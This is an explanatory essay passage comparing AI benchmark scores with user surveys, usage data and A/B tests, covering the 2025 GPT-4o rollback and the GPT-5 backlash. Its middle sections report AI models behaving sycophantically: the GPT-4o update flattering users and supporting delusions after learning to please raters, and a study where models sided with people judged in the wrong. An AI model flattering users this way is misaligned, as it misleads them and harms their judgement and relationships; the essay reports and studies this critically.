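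Scott's *You Finally Have a Yardstick for AI Chat* describes the company's next survey, of 420 users in May 2026. Scores ranged from 77.8 for Grok to 83.3 for ChatGPT, with no significant differences. The products differed more on Net Promoter Score, the percentage of people who rate their likelihood of recommending a product at 9 or 10 out of 10, minus the percentage who rate it at 6 or below. Claude scored 28% and ChatGPT 7%. If each of the four products had about 105 respondents, the margin of error on that gap would be around 20 points, so even this difference is uncertain.

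In early 2025, Claude's Net Promoter Score was 43% and ChatGPT's was 39%. Every product that MeasuringU covered in both years had a lower score in 2026, even though models improved enormously on benchmarks in between. Perhaps people now expect more, or perhaps the second survey reached less enthusiastic users. A change in how willing people are to recommend assistants doesn't show whether the assistants became more or less useful.

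Larger surveys have conflicting results. ACSI's *As AI Use Grows, Americans Worry About Losing Human Interaction* (2026) covers 2,711 adults and gives six AI products an overall satisfaction score of 73 out of 100, about the same as social media. The scores for each product are in ACSI's *AI Platforms* (2026). TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT* reports results from the polling company YouGov, which also counted former users. Here is how Claude and Gemini did in four of these surveys.

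| Survey | Measure | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and Sauro, early 2025 | Ease and usefulness, 0–100 | 77.3 | 84.5 |
| Awan and colleagues, late 2025 | Satisfaction, 1–5 | 3.80 | 3.51 |
| ACSI, March 2026 | Satisfaction, 0–100 | 73 | 76 |
| YouGov, in TechRadar, March–July 2026 | Net satisfaction | 56.2 | 46.5 |

Claude leads in two of the four surveys and Gemini in the other two. Because the surveys give conflicting results about which assistant people like more, a buyer can't use them to check whether a benchmark ranking is right.

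### What people use

People might still show their opinion of chatbots by which ones they use. According to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 44% of US adults used ChatGPT in February 2026, 24% used Gemini and 6% used Claude. These differences are too large to reflect quality alone.

The most direct comparison of usage with benchmark scores is The Stochastic Parrot's *Smartest isn't most used* (2026), an automated analysis of 26 models on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models. It compares each model's score on a combined index of benchmarks with the number of tokens the model processed in October 2026. The rank correlation was −0.13, which is indistinguishable from zero. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score and came fifth in usage. The most used model, GLM-5.3-Flash, scored below the median and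 processed about twice as many tokens as Claude Opus 5.5.

Price is an obvious explanation, since a developer who needs to sort a million customer comments may prefer a cheap model that is good enough. Among models with the same price, the estimated relationship between score and usage was slightly positive but very imprecise. A model scoring ten points higher on the index could have anywhere from less than half to more than three times the usage. The analysis therefore can't rule out that developers strongly prefer higher-scoring models at a given price.

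The choice of models also makes a positive relationship harder to find. Every model in the analysis had been among OpenRouter's 50 most used on at least one day, and a low-scoring model gets there only if it is cheap, fast or otherwise attractive. The usage data consist of developers' tokens, many of them from automated work, so they are weak evidence about people who type requests into a chat assistant.

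For those people, habit and distribution matter a great deal. Google can offer Gemini to people who already use its other products. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google in effect funds Gemini from its other businesses, while Anthropic charges a small group of Claude users much more. Price could also influence many users. When Awan and colleagues asked 69 paying ChatGPT users about a 25% price increase, fewer than half said they would keep their plan.

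User growth after a release isn't good evidence that the new model is better. Cohen and colleagues found that every major launch they tracked coincided with growth in the whole market, so Claude also gained users when OpenAI released a model. People don't have to leave one assistant to try another, and 82% of respondents in Awan and colleagues' survey used at least two.

Even estimates of a product's market share differ between sources. Cohen and colleagues put ChatGPT's share at around 79% in March 2026. Pearl (2026), in *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half*, cites an estimate of 46.4% for the end of May from the data company Sensor Tower, which had put it above 50% at the start of the year. ChatGPT can't have lost that many users in two months, so the March and May figures must measure different things.

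### An update that did well in testing

A developer can learn more from its own product, because it can decide which users get which model. OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, on some users before releasing it in April 2025, but withdrew it within days of the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company tested the update. OpenAI first ran its own benchmarks of mathematics, programming, chat and general usefulness, which it treats as "a proxy for how useful our model is for our users". It then ran an A/B test with a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of responses, and how they used ChatGPT. The benchmark results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly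 off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users.

The updated model was sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. It praised almost any idea and even supported delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the Sunday after the release and began restoring the earlier model on Monday.

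OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the problem. In one, it started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward, which weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating, so it was unlikely to reveal that the model had learned to please people too much. None of OpenAI's pre-release benchmarks tested for flattery. Such a test might have caught the problem, but probably only if it was run in the product itself. In Wang and colleagues' audit, Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28 points worse on a test of flattery in the chat window than through the API.

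OpenAI has since said that it will be willing to block a release over its testers' concerns even when an A/B test looks good.

### When people like advice that doesn't serve them

The GPT-4o case does not show whether flattery harms users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Before the experiments, they gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged all these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

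In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The chatbot sided with half of them and disapproved of what the other half had done. On a seven-point scale, the people it sided with rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its responses as higher quality and said they were more likely to use it again.

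In the other experiments, people imagined that one of the Reddit disputes was their own and read a response to it. The effects on their judgement were larger, and they again preferred the flattering response. Across the studies, flattery raised ratings of quality by about 9–15% and made people about 13% more likely to say they would return.

A company that ran an A/B test on ratings and repeat visits would therefore have chosen the flattering chatbot. The Reddit disputes give the clearest evidence on whether it was worse for people, because outsiders had agreed on who was in the wrong. In the conversations about real conflicts, nobody had heard the other side, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions straight after one conversation, not what people later did. The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so they can't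 separate the effect of flattery from that of disapproval.

The finding still matters because nearly all the evidence from products consists of ratings, votes and repeat visits. When someone asks for advice about a quarrel, the response that feels best can leave them worse off, and they may never find out. Voters' preference for long, well-formatted responses is a milder version of the same problem.

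### Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. ITPro's *OpenAI thought it hit a home run with GPT-5* lists the company's claims that the new model was faster at programming, better at reasoning and writing, and made fewer factual errors. ChatGPT would also automatically choose which version of the model should answer each request. The older models disappeared from people's accounts as soon as GPT-5 arrived, with no notice period (Willison, 2025).

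Many users were furious about losing OpenAI's older models. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, describes people who had treated those models as therapists or friends. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. OpenAI gave in, and by 12 August it had made GPT-4o available again to everyone with a paid plan.

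Too many things changed at once with GPT-5 to conclude that it was better on benchmarks and worse for users. The program that chose between versions broke down for part of a day, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman admitted in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. Some of the early complaints may therefore have been about weaker answers than the benchmarked model would have given. Other people missed GPT-4o's tone or resented having a choice taken away.

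OpenAI addressed several of these complaints. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT users revolt over GPT-5 release* reports that the company let people choose between automatic, fast and slower "thinking" modes, raised the limit for the thinking mode to 3,000 messages a week, and started work on a warmer version of GPT-5. Only the warmer version involves changing how the model itself responds.

The people who complained were also not a random sample. Someone who got a better answer about a tax form from GPT-5 had little reason to post about it. People who relied on GPT-4o for comfort did lose something, although some of what they missed may have been the kind of agreement that Cheng and colleagues found pleasant and unhelpful.

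### What companies could find out

Without random assignment, a better assistant can easily have less satisfied users. Suppose that a new model earns 4.2 points out of 5 from casual users and 3.4 from demanding ones, while an older model earns 4.0 and 3.2. The new model is better for both groups. But if three quarters of its users are demanding, compared with one quarter of the older model's, the averages are

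$$\text{new: } 0.25 \times 4.2 + 0.75 \times 3.4 = 3.6$$

$$\text{old: } 0.75 \times 4.0 + 0.25 \times 3.2 = 3.8$$

and the older model appears to be ahead. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as experience with technology, but not for those they haven't.

A company that assigns its users to models at random avoids this problem, and it has enough users to detect effects that no laboratory could. Suppose that 70% of people solve the problem they brought to the assistant, and that a new model would raise this to 71%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the company would need about

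$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{0.01^2} \approx 33{,}000$$

people with each model. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in early 2026, so OpenAI could run such a test on a tiny fraction of them.

It is hard to find out whether people solved their problem. Message counts don't show this, because someone who needs four attempts to get an answer about a tax form sends more messages than someone who gets it on the first. The company could instead ask a sample of users a week or a month later whether the form was accepted, the code still worked or the landlord returned the deposit. It could also check whether people came back with the same question. Many users would ignore the survey, and those who also use another assistant may have found the answer there. Random assignment should make these problems similar for both models, unless the models affect who replies.

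Companies already run A/B tests before releases, but they seldom publish the results. If a developer published the results of several dozen tests and each model's benchmark scores, anyone could check whether larger score gains went with larger benefits to users. The developer would have to include the models it decided not to release. Microsoft's translation records, by contrast, had no ratings of the versions that BLEU had ruled out.
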